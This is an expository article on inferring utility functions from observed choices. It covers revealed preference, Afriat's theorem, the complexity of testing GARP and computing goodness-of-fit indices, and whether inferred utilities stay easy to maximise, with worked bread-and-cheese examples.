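# Inferring a utility function from observed behaviour: how hard it is, and whether tractable utility functions stay tractable

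## The inference problem and what "tractable" means in it

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about. Economists and computer scientists model the agent as acting to maximize that number, or its expected value when outcomes are uncertain. To infer a utility function, an observer looks at what the agent did and searches for numbers under which those actions were the best available.

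Paul Samuelson introduced the subject to economics in 1938, with shoppers as the agents, and economists still call it revealed preference. Econometricians and machine-learning researchers later studied versions in which the agent makes a long sequence of decisions. The machine-learning version is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and describe some of their uses. Econometricians estimated Danish households' preferences over cars to compute the effects of a lower tax on new cars. Engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend better routes.

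The Danish example used the inferred function to predict people's behaviour, while the Google example used it as an objective for a machine to pursue. In the second use, a machine might infer the right utility function and still have no feasible way to maximise it, a difficulty that the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano debated in 2016.

### Several utility functions for one set of choices

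Suppose an observer watches an agent choose drinks from menus of two. The agent chooses coffee over tea, coffee over water, and tea over water. These three choices are the observed behaviour. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does after every possible history of observations, including histories with menus that nobody has offered yet.

A utility function rationalises the observed behaviour if, for every observed menu, it assigns the chosen option at least as high a value as every other option. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, use the same definition for shoppers, where the menu is the set of bundles the shopper could afford.

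Any numbers that put coffee above tea and tea above water will do. Here are three such functions, with the expected utility of a coin flip between coffee and water:

| Function | Coffee | Tea | Water | Coin flip | Tea or coin flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Indifferent |
| B | 100 | 2 | 1 | 50.5 | Coin flip |
| C | 3 | 2.9 | 0 | 1.5 | Tea |

The agent's choices from the three original menus could not distinguish between A, B and C. The three utility functions predict different choices once the agent has to choose between tea for certain and the coin flip, because utility numbers represent an attitude to risk as well as a ranking.

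However, multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, never changes which gamble has the higher expected utility. A utility function over N outcomes therefore has only N − 2 independent numbers to find, as *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) points out. With three drinks, that leaves one number. If water is fixed at 0 and coffee at 1, tea is 0.5 under A, about 0.01 under B and about 0.97 under C.

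An observer who can choose the menus finds this number quickly. The observer offers the agent a choice between tea and a gamble that yields coffee with probability p and water otherwise, and the agent takes tea if tea's number is above p. If p is always set at the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, so ten answers locate tea's number to within a thousandth. An observer who can only watch has to wait for informative menus to appear.

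A constant utility function is consistent with any observed choices. If coffee, tea and water all have utility 0, every choice among them is optimal because no option is better. Dziewulski and colleagues conclude that utility maximisation has no testable consequences unless the observer restricts the utility functions. Requiring that more of every good be strictly better excludes the constant function, and some sets of purchases then fit no utility function that meets this requirement.

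The other trivial fit gives 1 to any course of action that follows the agent's policy exactly and 0 to every other. If the agent picks coffee over tea on Monday and tea over coffee on Tuesday, a function of the drink alone can fit this only by scoring the two drinks equally, but a function of both the day and the drink can score the chosen drink higher each day. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that under a function that copies the policy, the policy is optimal whatever the agent believes about the world. Such a function only restates the policy, so an observer who has seen part of the policy must still guess the rest. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this type of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone cannot determine the utility function of an agent whose mistakes are unknown, a conclusion Kosoy disputes.

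So the observer has to decide in advance which utility functions to allow, and that decision also determines how hard the rest of the problem is.

### Evaluating, maximising and inferring

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. For utility functions, "tractable" can describe three tasks. Evaluating a utility function means computing the number it assigns to one outcome. Maximising it means finding the best available outcome or the best policy. Inferring it means recovering it from behaviour.

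Evaluation usually takes the least computation of the three, but it needs the function to have some structure. Thirty yes-or-no features describe about a billion possible outcomes, and an arbitrary utility function needs a separate number for nearly every one. So in practice people work with functions that have a short formula or program.

A short formula can be very hard to maximise. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, describe a shopper for electronic gadgets. Each product has a price and a few features, such as making calls or playing recordings. The shopper's utility is 1 if the bundle covers every feature on a list and 0 if it misses any. Evaluating a bundle is easy, but finding an affordable one that scores 1 may mean searching through 2ⁿ combinations of n products. Good algorithms often avoid such searches, but the shopper's problem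 restates a covering problem known to be NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, remains unproven. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of the conjecture for algebraic circuits, which compute only by adding and multiplying. But Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains that the proof supplies no technique for the original question. Every hardness result that rests on NP-hardness therefore assumes that P ≠ NP.

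Whether a utility function is easy to maximise also depends on what is on offer. Suppose a shopper has $10 and can choose from three goods: a lamp that costs $6 and is worth 7 to the shopper, and two chairs that cost $5 and are worth 5 each. The utility of a bundle is the sum of its parts. If the shop sells fractions of goods, the shopper can maximise utility by buying in order of value per dollar until the money runs out, as Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) observe for utilities of this kind in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*. The shopper gets the whole lamp and four fifths of a chair, worth 11 in total. If the shop sells only whole goods, the shopper who follows the same rule buys the lamp and has $4 left over, for a utility of 7, although the two chairs would have given 10. Maximising the same utility function is now the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when there are many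 goods and finely graded prices.

Tractability also depends on how the utility function is written down. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a shopper with a complete list of bundles and their values could find the best bundle in one pass. Maximisation would then take time proportional to the length of the input, but only because the input would be exponentially long. They think a formula is closer to how people value bundles, since nobody keeps such a list.

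Few utility functions are easy to maximise on every menu in a rich enough collection. Camara's *Tractable Choice* considers an agent that cares about many uncertain quantities, such as the incomes x₁, …, xₙ from n investments. Suppose the agent's utility function is symmetric, meaning that the agent does not mind if any two quantities are swapped. Then, if P ≠ NP, maximising expected utility exactly is tractable only for functions of the form u(x) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ), and it is NP-hard for every other symmetric function. The sum is easy to maximise because Camara's menus let the agent settle each quantity separately, without a shared budget that would reintroduce the knapsack problem.

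Camara also proved versions without the symmetry condition, but they assume a form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which says that certain NP-hard problems need fully exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 (mentioned by Aaronson, 2026, in *Podcast about the Topic*). The form Camara uses is therefore also false, because it rules out even more algorithms. The symmetric theorem does not depend on the hypothesis.

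NP-hardness concerns the worst case. An algorithm may take a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest, and an agent could stop it after a minute and settle for something worse if it has not finished. Camara accepts that this is sensible behaviour, but it is not exact maximisation, and the definition of rationalising requires every observed choice to be optimal.

Inference requires both data and computation. The sample complexity is the number of observations an observer needs before the inferred function predicts new choices reliably. Zadimoghaddam and Roth stress that predicting new choices is more demanding than rationalising, which requires only a fit to past choices. They call a method efficient when both its running time and its sample complexity grow polynomially in the number of goods and in 1/δ, where δ is the error rate the observer tolerates.

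Computation can be the obstacle even when the data are already in hand. Studies of supermarket purchases routinely assume that preferences are separable, which means roughly that a household's ranking of grocery baskets does not depend on the rest of its spending. *Testing for separability is hard* (2014) argues that no practical test can decide whether a large data set fits this assumption, which is looser than Camara's sum. In sequential problems, the difficulty of maximising also compounds the difficulty of inferring. Rawat and Rust explain that the usual methods try a series of candidate reward functions (utility functions that add up numbers received at each step) and solve the agent's whole decision problem for each one.

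The agent's difficulty in maximising can also mislead the observer. Gilboa and colleagues describe John, who spends a little over $3 every morning on a latte and a newspaper and believes he cannot afford a car. His friend Mary points out that the same money would cover a small car at $99 a month, and he switches. An observer who had seen only the mornings would have concluded that John preferred the latte and newspaper to the car, when he had never compared them. Camara proves a related result for many natural objectives, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. An agent with limited computing time can guarantee itself a fixed share of the best possible payoff only by choosing in ways that no utility function rationalises, apart from trivial fits. Some fast methods guarantee half the best payoff, so an agent can pursue a definite goal quite well while its choices fit no utility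 function that an observer could usefully infer.

### What it means to preserve a class

Suppose the observed agent's utility function belongs to some class, such as the functions that an agent can maximise in polynomial time on the menus in question. Inference preserves the class if the objective it produces also belongs to the class. "The objective" could mean either of two things here.

One is the inferred utility function, which the observer writes down at the end. An observer can keep it inside the class by searching only there, though the search may then become the hard part. The restriction can also reduce accuracy when the agent's true utility function lies outside the class. Zadimoghaddam and Roth give a short argument for this, using an agent that somehow maximises an intractable utility function. If an easily maximised function predicted all the agent's future purchases, maximising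 it would be a fast way to maximise the original, and by assumption no fast way exists. An easily maximised function can therefore fit the agent's past purchases but cannot keep predicting its future ones.

The other objective is the total utility function. It belongs to a second agent, an assistant that watches the first agent and then acts on its behalf. The assistant does not know the first agent's utility function u. If it has seen observations o and is considering a response y, it can score y by averaging u(y) over the functions u that might lie behind o, each weighted by its probability:

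W(o, y) = E[u(y) | o].

In the drinks example, suppose the assistant has seen the three original choices and thinks every position for tea between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Tea then has an expected value of 0.5, so the assistant would rather serve a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee. If it then sees the agent choose tea over the coin flip, tea must lie between 0.5 and 1. Its expected value rises to 0.75, and the assistant serves tea instead of the gamble.

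Evaluating W includes the inference, because the assistant has to work out which utility functions the observations support before it can score even one response. So W may lie outside the class even if every possible u is in it, and whether it does has to be settled case by case.

How much it matters that tractability is preserved depends on how the inferred function will be used. Comparing two finished plans only requires evaluating the function. But if a machine is to act on it, some feasible agent must be able to pursue it, and even a correct utility function is of little use otherwise. For example, a machine given the gadget shopper's function could quickly check whether a bundle is satisfactory but might never find one.

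In every case, we therefore need to ask what the observer sees, which utility functions are allowed, how much data and computation inference needs, and in which of the two senses, if either, it preserves the class. In the drinks example, the observer sees choices from menus that include gambles, and any assignment of numbers to the three drinks is allowed. If the observer can choose the menus, each extra binary digit of precision requires one more choice. Inference preserves the class in both senses, because an average of functions on three drinks is again a function on three drinks, and maximising it over a short menu takes a few comparisons.

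## Shopping data: every consistent consumer can be given an easy utility function

Shopping data list, for each of n trips, the prices of all the goods and the bundle the shopper bought. An observer can use the prices to work out what any other bundle would have cost on that trip, and so which bundles the shopper could have bought instead. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to tell whether such data fit a utility function, and how to write one down if they do.

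Afriat's theorem needs only a weak restriction on the utility functions. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, require that every bundle have another close to it that the shopper prefers. This excludes the constant function and ensures that the shopper always spends the whole budget, so the observer can treat the amount spent as the budget.

### Checking three purchases

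Suppose a shop sells loaves of bread and whole cheeses, and a shopper visits it in three different weeks. The last three columns give the cost of each bundle at that week's prices.

| Week | Loaf | Cheese | Bought | Bundle 1 | Bundle 2 | Bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | Bundle 1: 4 loaves, 1 cheese | $6 | $7 | $14 |
| 2 | $1 | $3 | Bundle 2: 3 loaves, 2 cheeses | $7 | $9 | $20 |
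| 3 | $3 | $1 | Bundle 3: 2 loaves, 6 cheeses | $13 | $11 | $12 |

In week 2 the shopper spent $9 on bundle 2 when bundle 1 cost $7, so bundle 2 must be at least as good as bundle 1. In week 3 the shopper spent $12 on bundle 3 when bundle 2 cost $11, so bundle 3 must be at least as good as bundle 2. Bundle 1 was too expensive in week 3, but the observer can rank it below bundle 3 by comparing both with bundle 2.

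If a chain of this kind returns to its starting point, all the bundles in the loop must be equally good. But if one of them was strictly cheaper than the bundle the shopper bought instead, the shopper could have used the spare money to get something slightly better than the cheaper bundle, and therefore better than the actual purchase. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this inconsistency by requiring each bundle in a loop to cost exactly as much as the one the shopper bought in its place.

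The three purchases satisfy GARP because they contain no loops. In week 1 the shopper could not afford either of the other bundles, and in week 2 the shopper could not afford bundle 3.

Anyone who maximises a utility function of the permitted kind satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the much less obvious converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function rationalises it. The function can always be chosen to be continuous, increasing in every good, and concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. Fostel and colleagues point out that no finite set of purchases can refute these three properties, because data that fit any permitted utility function also fit one with all three.

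### From the purchases to a formula

To build the function, the observer looks for two numbers per trip. The first, φᵢ, is the utility of the bundle bought on trip i. The second, λᵢ, is positive and represents the utility of an extra dollar on that trip. Writing pᵢ·x for the cost of bundle x at trip i's prices, the numbers must satisfy the Afriat inequalities for every pair of trips i and j:

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

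In words, if bundle j costs more than bundle i at trip i's prices, it can be worth more than bundle i, but at most in proportion to the extra cost. If it costs less, it must be worth less, at least in proportion to the saving.

Fostel and colleagues find the numbers one trip at a time. When the data contain no loops, there is always a trip on which the shopper could afford none of the other bundles. The observer sets that trip aside to deal with last, then repeats the search among the remaining trips. In the example, week 1 goes last and week 2 second to last, so the observer starts with week 3.

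The starting values are arbitrary, so we set φ₃ = 12 and λ₃ = 1. Bundle 2 cost $1 less than bundle 3 in week 3, so φ₂ can be at most 11, and we set it to 11. With λ₂ = 1, the inequality in the other direction holds easily, since bundle 3 would have cost $11 more than bundle 2 in week 2. Bundle 1 cost $2 less than bundle 2 in week 2, so we set φ₁ = 9. Bundle 2 is worth 2 more than bundle 1 but would have cost only $1 more in week 1, so λ₁ must be at least 2, and we set it to 2. This last step relies on the order of the trips. Every other bundle was more expensive in week 1, so a large enough λ₁ is sure to satisfy all the remaining inequalities.

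The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the n values φᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ). For b loaves and c cheeses, this comes to

u(b, c) = min{2b + 4c − 3, b + 3c + 2, 3b + c}.

The three purchases score 9, 11 and 12. The week 1 budget allowed only bundles with b + 2c ≤ 6. For these, 2b + 4c − 3 is at most 9, so none can score above 9, and the week 1 purchase was optimal. The second and third expressions show in the same way that the purchases in weeks 2 and 3 were optimal.

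If the shop sells fractions of goods, this function is also easy to maximise at new prices. The shopper looks for the largest number t that is no greater than any of the n expressions, subject to the budget. This is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. So for divisible goods, Afriat's construction yields a tractable utility function whenever the data fit any utility function.

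However, Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the function. The inequalities in the example also hold with λ₁ = 4, which changes the first expression to 4b + 8c − 15. Both functions rationalise all three purchases, but they give different rankings of bundles that the shopper never bought. The original function assigns 7 to three loaves and one cheese and 6 to one loaf and three cheeses. The new function assigns 5 and 6, which reverses the ranking. If the shopper could not afford any of the other observed bundles when making each purchase, the observer can choose the numbers to rank the purchases in any order.

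### The cost of the test

A direct check of GARP would go through every possible loop, and the number of loops grows exponentially with n. In 1982 Hal Varian avoided this by computing whether a chain connects each pair of purchases, which takes about n³ steps. *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, reduced this to about n².

Their method first draws an arrow from each purchase to every other bundle the shopper could have afforded at the time. A standard algorithm then sorts the purchases into groups, so that within a group arrows lead from any purchase to any other, directly or through other purchases. Every loop lies inside a single group, and every arrow inside a group is part of some loop, so the data satisfy GARP exactly when every arrow inside a group joins two bundles that cost the same. There are at most about n² arrows, and the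 method examines each one a fixed number of times, so 10,000 purchases take around 10⁸ steps, against 10¹² for Varian's method. Computing the costs beforehand takes about n² steps for each good on sale.

No test for GARP can take fewer than about n log n steps. Talla Nobibon and colleagues prove this by turning a list of whole numbers k₁, …, kₘ into shopping data. On trip i, good i costs kᵢ + 0.1 and every other good j costs kⱼ − 0.1. The shopper buys one unit of good i and nothing else. The shopper could have afforded purchase j on trip i exactly when kᵢ ≥ kⱼ, so two purchases form a loop exactly when their numbers are equal. A fast test for GARP would therefore give an equally fast way to check a list for repeated numbers, which earlier work had shown takes at least about m log m steps. The gap between n log n and n² matters little in practice, since both are feasible for large data sets.

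Once the data have passed, the method of Fostel and colleagues finds the numbers φᵢ and λᵢ in about n² further steps if there are no loops, and about n³ if there are loops of equally expensive bundles.

### When the shop sells only whole goods

Polisson and Quah observe that Afriat's theory assumes goods come in continuous quantities, whereas real goods are often discrete. The shopper's problem is NP-hard when goods are discrete, and Gilboa and colleagues consider it unlikely that a person could solve it optimally.

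Afriat's formula has the same difficulty. After a single purchase, it has only one expression, the cost of a bundle at the old prices, up to a constant and a positive multiple. Maximising it at new prices means finding the affordable bundle that would have cost the most at the old prices. If the goods come only in whole units, this is a version of the knapsack problem, so it is NP-hard when there are many goods.

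Other standard constructions do not help either. Echenique (2013), in *Complexity*, reports a result he proved with Christopher Chambers that any consistent data on indivisible goods fit a supermodular utility function, under which having more of one good never makes another less valuable. The data also fit a submodular one, under which having more of one good never makes another more valuable. But both kinds are hard to maximise on a budget.

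In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010), Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman nevertheless found a construction that works. They proved that any data set that fits some utility maximiser also fits one whose utility function can be maximised in strongly polynomial time, where the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many prices and quantities there are, not on how many digits each has.

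For indivisible goods, Echenique uses a slightly stricter definition of rationalising, under which each purchase must be strictly better than everything else the shopper could afford. This rules out ties, so the data must contain no loops of distinct bundles at all, a condition called the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP).

Instead of starting from a formula for utility, the three authors start from a rule for choosing. The observer first puts all the past purchases in a single order that respects every revealed preference, which is possible because there are no loops. Given new prices and a new budget, the rule has two steps:

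1. Find the highest-ranked past purchase that the shopper can now afford.
2. Spend the rest of the money on as much as possible of the first good, then as much as possible of the second, and so on through a fixed list.

In the example, bundle 3 ranks first, bundle 2 second and bundle 1 third. Suppose that in a later week a loaf costs $2, a cheese costs $3 and the shopper has $17. Bundle 3 would cost $22, but bundle 2 costs $12, so the rule starts with bundle 2's three loaves and two cheeses. The remaining $5 buys two more loaves, making five loaves and two cheeses, with $1 left over.

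The rule reproduces all past purchases. In week 2, for instance, the highest-ranked affordable bundle was bundle 2, and buying it left no money to spend. With n past purchases, the rule requires n affordability checks and then a single pass through the list of goods.

Someone who follows this rule is maximising a utility function. Echenique proves that the rule's choices satisfy SARP at all prices and budgets. The ranking can also be described directly. A bundle contains a past purchase if it has at least as much of every good. Of any two bundles, the better one contains the higher-ranked past purchase. If both contain the same best past purchase, or neither contains any, the better bundle has more of the first good, with ties settled by the second good, and so on. The rule always picks the best affordable bundle in this ranking. Bundles of whole goods can be listed one after another, so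 they can always be given numbers that follow the ranking, and these numbers are the utility function.

This ranking is rather contrived, since no one thinks that shoppers compare groceries by checking which of their old baskets each new one contains. It also relies on a list that grows with every purchase. Echenique shows that some growth is unavoidable. Even with two goods, any algorithm that reads n purchases and makes choices consistent with them takes at least about n steps in the worst case, and storing the resulting rule can take at least about n log n bits. But the list is only as long as the data, so the function is easy to maximise, and not just by comparison with an enormous input.

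### What "no empirical consequences" means

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman conclude that computational constraints have "no empirical consequences whatsoever" for the theory of the consumer. They are responding to computer scientists who had criticised economics for assuming that people solve intractable problems. In his talk, Echenique replies that the theory claims only that people behave as if they were maximising a utility function. He says an economist can learn nothing from shopping data about whether consumers can solve hard problems.

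Suppose that one shopper has unlimited computing power and maximises an NP-hard utility function perfectly, while another can use only fast procedures. The second shopper could have produced any finite record of the first's purchases. An observer who considers only easily maximised functions can therefore still fit any such record. Inference preserves tractability in the first of the two senses defined earlier, because the inferred utility function can always be one that is easy to maximise at every combination of prices and budget.

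The theorem does not show that the shopper's real utility function is easy to maximise. Gilboa's gadget shopper still faces an NP-hard problem, and the easy function that fits their past purchases does not help them solve it. An easy function that fits past purchases also may not predict what the shopper will buy next. In the example, the two-step rule and the original Afriat function both fit the three weeks of data, but with $17 to spend, the rule gives five loaves and two cheeses, while the Afriat function is highest at four loaves and three cheeses.

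The theorem also does not cover the total utility function, which an assistant would form by averaging over the many functions that fit the data. Some of these may be hard to maximise, so the average may be hard to maximise too, even though one of them is easy. The assistant could adopt the easy function and ignore the others, but that choice would be arbitrary.

Camara stresses that this result concerns only finite data sets in a model of consumer choice. In his own model of choice among gambles, where expected utility leaves much less freedom in constructing a utility function, computational limits have observable consequences. If P ≠ NP, someone who saw a symmetric agent adjust one investment in response to another could conclude that the agent does not always maximise exactly in polynomial time.

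### Shoppers who make mistakes

The results so far require data that fit a utility function perfectly. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, note that real data sets typically contain loops and so fail the test. An observer can then measure how far the data are from consistency, and the difficulty of computing this distance depends on the measure used.

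Suppose that in a fourth week loaves and cheeses both cost $1, and the shopper spends $9 on one loaf and eight cheeses. Bundle 3 would have cost $8 that week. In week 3, the shopper spent $12 on bundle 3 when the new bundle would have cost $11. The two choices form a loop that violates GARP, because in each week the other week's bundle was strictly cheaper than the one the shopper chose.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how much money the shopper would have to be wasting to explain the inconsistencies in their purchases. The observer picks a share e between 0 and 1 and counts a bundle as a rejected alternative only if it cost no more than e times the bill. Lowering e removes arrows, and the index is the threshold below which the violations disappear. In the example, the new bundle cost 11/12 of the week 3 bill, and bundle 3 cost 8/9 of the week 4 bill. Both arrows are needed for the loop,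 so it disappears once e falls below 11/12. The index is about 0.92, so the purchases look consistent if we allow for slightly more than 8% of the budget being wasted.

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for this index in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*. The arrows change only when e equals the ratio of a rejected bundle's cost to the bill, and there are fewer than n² of these ratios. The algorithm sorts the ratios and repeatedly tests the middle one, discarding half of the remaining ratios each time. For 10,000 purchases, this takes about 27 consistency tests. With the quadratic test for GARP, the total is about n² log n steps.

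The Houtman-Maks index is instead the size of the largest consistent subset of the purchases. In the example it is 3, because deleting either week 3 or week 4 removes the loop. The inferred utility function depends on which week the observer deletes. Bundle 3 ranks above the new bundle if the observer deletes week 4, and below it if the observer deletes week 3.

Cherchye and colleagues show that this index is NP-hard to compute, by a reduction from the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a network with no two joined. The reduction turns a network into shopping data by creating one good and one trip for each point. On trip i the shopper buys one unit of good i for $1. Every good whose point is joined to i costs almost nothing on that trip, and every other good costs $2. If two points are joined, their purchases contradict each other, since each good was very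 cheap when the shopper bought the other. Purchases for unjoined points don't conflict, because neither was affordable in place of the other. The largest consistent set of purchases therefore corresponds to the largest independent set.

The same reduction implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent set that is at least a fixed fraction of the size of the largest one, however small the fraction.

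Two more indices are NP-hard. Varian's index allows a different e for each trip and keeps these values as close to 1 as possible overall. Cherchye and colleagues use almost the same construction to prove that it is hard. The minimum cost index assigns a weight to removing individual arrows rather than whole purchases, and Shiozawa proves that it is NP-hard in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*. Afriat's index avoids this difficulty because it uses the same e for all trips, so a search only has to adjust that one value. The other indices require a separate decision about each purchase or arrow, and the number of combinations is exponential.

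For an observer who wants to explain as many purchases as possible, the only hard part is thus deciding which purchases to treat as mistakes. Once the observer has found the largest consistent set, the construction of Echenique, Golovin and Wierman provides a utility function for it that is easy to maximise.

### Two goods are easy and three are hard

The reduction from independent set uses as many goods as purchases. Boodaghians and Vetta asked how many goods are needed to make the problem hard. Their problem is to find the fewest purchases that must be deleted to make the rest consistent, which is equivalent to finding the largest consistent set. They found that, when all bundles are distinct and there are no ties, the problem is solvable in polynomial time with two goods and NP-complete with three or more.

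Two goods are easier because any loop of purchases contains a loop of just two, so the observer only has to delete at least one purchase from each conflicting pair. This is still NP-hard for arbitrary patterns of conflict, but Boodaghians and Vetta prove that with two goods the conflicts always form a perfect graph. In a perfect graph, for any subset of the purchases, the number of colours needed to give conflicting purchases different colours equals the size of the largest group in which all the purchases conflict with each other. A polynomial-time algorithm from the 1980s solves the deletion problem for all perfect graphs.

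With three goods, one can place the bundles on the surface of a sphere. Each budget is then a plane that slices off the part of the sphere containing the bundles the shopper could afford. These slices become discs when flattened onto a page, and one can arrange the discs very freely. Boodaghians and Vetta use overlapping discs to encode an NP-complete family of logic puzzles, so that deleting few enough purchases amounts to solving the puzzle.

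When the number of goods is unlimited, polynomial-time algorithms can find a set of deletions at most about log n · log log n times the minimum size. Boodaghians and Vetta note that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture holds.

These are worst-case results, and real data sets may be easier. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) mentions that economists have successfully used integer programming on NP-hard problems in revealed preference. But Cherchye and colleagues quote researchers who found the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices demanding to compute even for moderately large data sets.

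### Preferences with an ideal point

Afriat's function always increases with more of any good. This is reasonable for groceries but not for political opinions, where a person may have an ideal level of taxation and dislike anything above or below it. The economist Avner Seror designed a survey for such cases and used it to study the political preferences of French respondents. Each respondent answers the same m questions in each of n rounds, and a different linear constraint limits the possible combinations of answers each time. The observer tries to explain the answers with a concave utility function that peaks at an unknown ideal point.

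A shopper always prefers the more expensive side of the budget line, but a survey respondent prefers whichever side contains their ideal point, so the observer has to determine the preferred side for each round. Seror requires that the move from the answer to the ideal point be in the preferred direction on every question. Once the observer knows the preferred sides, the rest is an ordinary GARP test, with the signs of the "prices" reversed where necessary. But n rounds with two sides each give 2ⁿ possible patterns of preferred sides.

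He and Hu prove that at most 2(m + 1)n of these patterns can occur, apart from the cases where the ideal point coincides with one of the observed answers. With 10 questions and 20 rounds, this leaves at most 440 patterns out of about a million. The proof compares a candidate ideal point with the respondent's answers to the first question. If the two differ in some round, the direction of the difference determines the preferred side for that round, because under Seror's requirement all the other questions must agree. Only the rounds where the first answer exactly matches the candidate's remain undecided, and these are compared on the second question, and so on. Each stage depends only on which of the observed answers the candidate lies between, so there are few cases to distinguish.

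The observer runs a GARP test for each pattern, and then for each observed answer, treating that answer as a possible ideal point. The procedure takes polynomial time. If some test succeeds, a linear program finds a utility function like Afriat's, but with a maximum at the ideal point. Finding the respondent's best answer under a new constraint is again a linear program, so the inferred function is also easy to maximise.

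Respondents who make mistakes pose the same problem as shoppers who do. He and Hu show that finding the largest set of rounds that fits a single ideal point is NP-hard. They convert any set of T purchases into a survey by turning each purchase into one round and adding T + 1 rounds whose answers all lie at the same point. The largest consistent set of rounds must include these extra ones, which confine the ideal point to a region where the preferred sides in the other rounds match those of the original shopper. That set is then T + 1 larger than the largest consistent set of purchases, so a fast algorithm for the survey problem would also compute the Houtman-Maks index quickly.

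## Predicting the next purchase: which classes of utility can be learned

A utility function that fits a shopper's past purchases may not predict the next one. To define prediction precisely, Zadimoghaddam and Roth assume that each day's prices and budget are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that the observer does not know. The observer sees m purchases, chooses a hypothesis about the shopper's utility function, and uses it to predict purchases at new prices and budgets drawn from the same distribution. The predicted bundle is the one that maximises the hypothesised utility function within the budget, and the prediction is correct if the shopper values that bundle exactly as much as the one they buy.

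A method δ-learns a class of utility functions if, for every function in the class and every distribution of budgets, it has probability at least 1 − δ of producing a hypothesis that is correct on at least a share 1 − δ of fresh draws. The first δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the second for rare budgets the observer has had no chance to learn about.

### Why some restriction is necessary

In *Learning from revealed preference* (2006), Beigman and Vohra introduced this statistical version of the problem and proved that no method can solve it if the utility function can be any continuous, concave and increasing function.

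These functions can fit even erratic purchases. Suppose bread and cheese always cost $1 a unit, the shop sells fractions of a unit, and the shopper's budget varies between $10 and $11. The shopper could buy eight loaves with a budget of $10.00, two with $10.01 and eight again with $10.02, spending the rest on cheese each time. A larger budget always covers what the shopper bought with a smaller one, and never the reverse, so the revealed preferences cannot form a loop. Afriat's theorem therefore guarantees that some utility function rationalises the purchases, whatever their pattern.

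The fat-shattering dimension measures this flexibility. Each budget in a set is given a threshold, such as five loaves. The class shatters the set with margin γ if, for every way of labelling the budgets "high" and "low", some shopper in the class buys at least γ/2 above the threshold at every high budget and at least γ/2 below it at every low one. The dimension at margin γ is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Beigman and Vohra use a version for whole bundles, with parallel planes instead of thresholds. In the example, the class shatters any number of budgets between $10 and $11 with a margin of six loaves, so its dimension at that margin is infinite.

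Suppose there are 2,000 such budgets, all equally likely, and the observer sees 1,000 purchases. At least half of the budgets remain unseen, and any pattern of purchases on them is consistent with the data. If the shopper's choices were set by coin flips, the observer can only guess on the unseen budgets, and will on average be wrong on at least a quarter of newly drawn budgets. The same bound holds for any sample size when there are twice as many budgets as observed purchases.

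An observer may still be able to predict a particular shopper eventually. In *Exact inference from finite market data*, Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) consider shoppers with smooth preferences whose purchases gradually fill out a whole range of bundles. They prove that finitely many observations reveal any strict preference between two bundles in that range. But the number needed depends on the shopper and the two bundles, so the observer cannot fix it in advance.

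Beigman and Vohra restored learnability by limiting how abruptly purchases can change. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) states the limit as a Lipschitz condition: if prices and income change by some distance, the purchase changes by at most L times that distance. The shopper above, who swaps six loaves for cheese over one cent, would need an L of about 850. For any two budgets in a shattered set, some shopper's purchases are more than γ apart, so the budgets must be more than γ/L apart. Only finitely many such budgets fit into a bounded range of prices and incomes, so the dimension is finite.

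The limit has to apply to purchases, because a limit on the steepness of the utility function would exclude none of the shoppers in the example. Multiplying a utility function by a small positive constant flattens it without changing any choice.

Even with the limit, the sample size is impractical. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is (L/ε)^(ℓ+1)/ε² for ℓ goods, where ε is the average distance the observer tolerates between predicted and actual bundles. With ten goods, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹³ purchases. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that the proof never uses the fact that the purchases come from a demand function. The proof would work equally well for a smooth buying habit that doesn't maximise any utility function.

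### Learning linear utilities from price ratios

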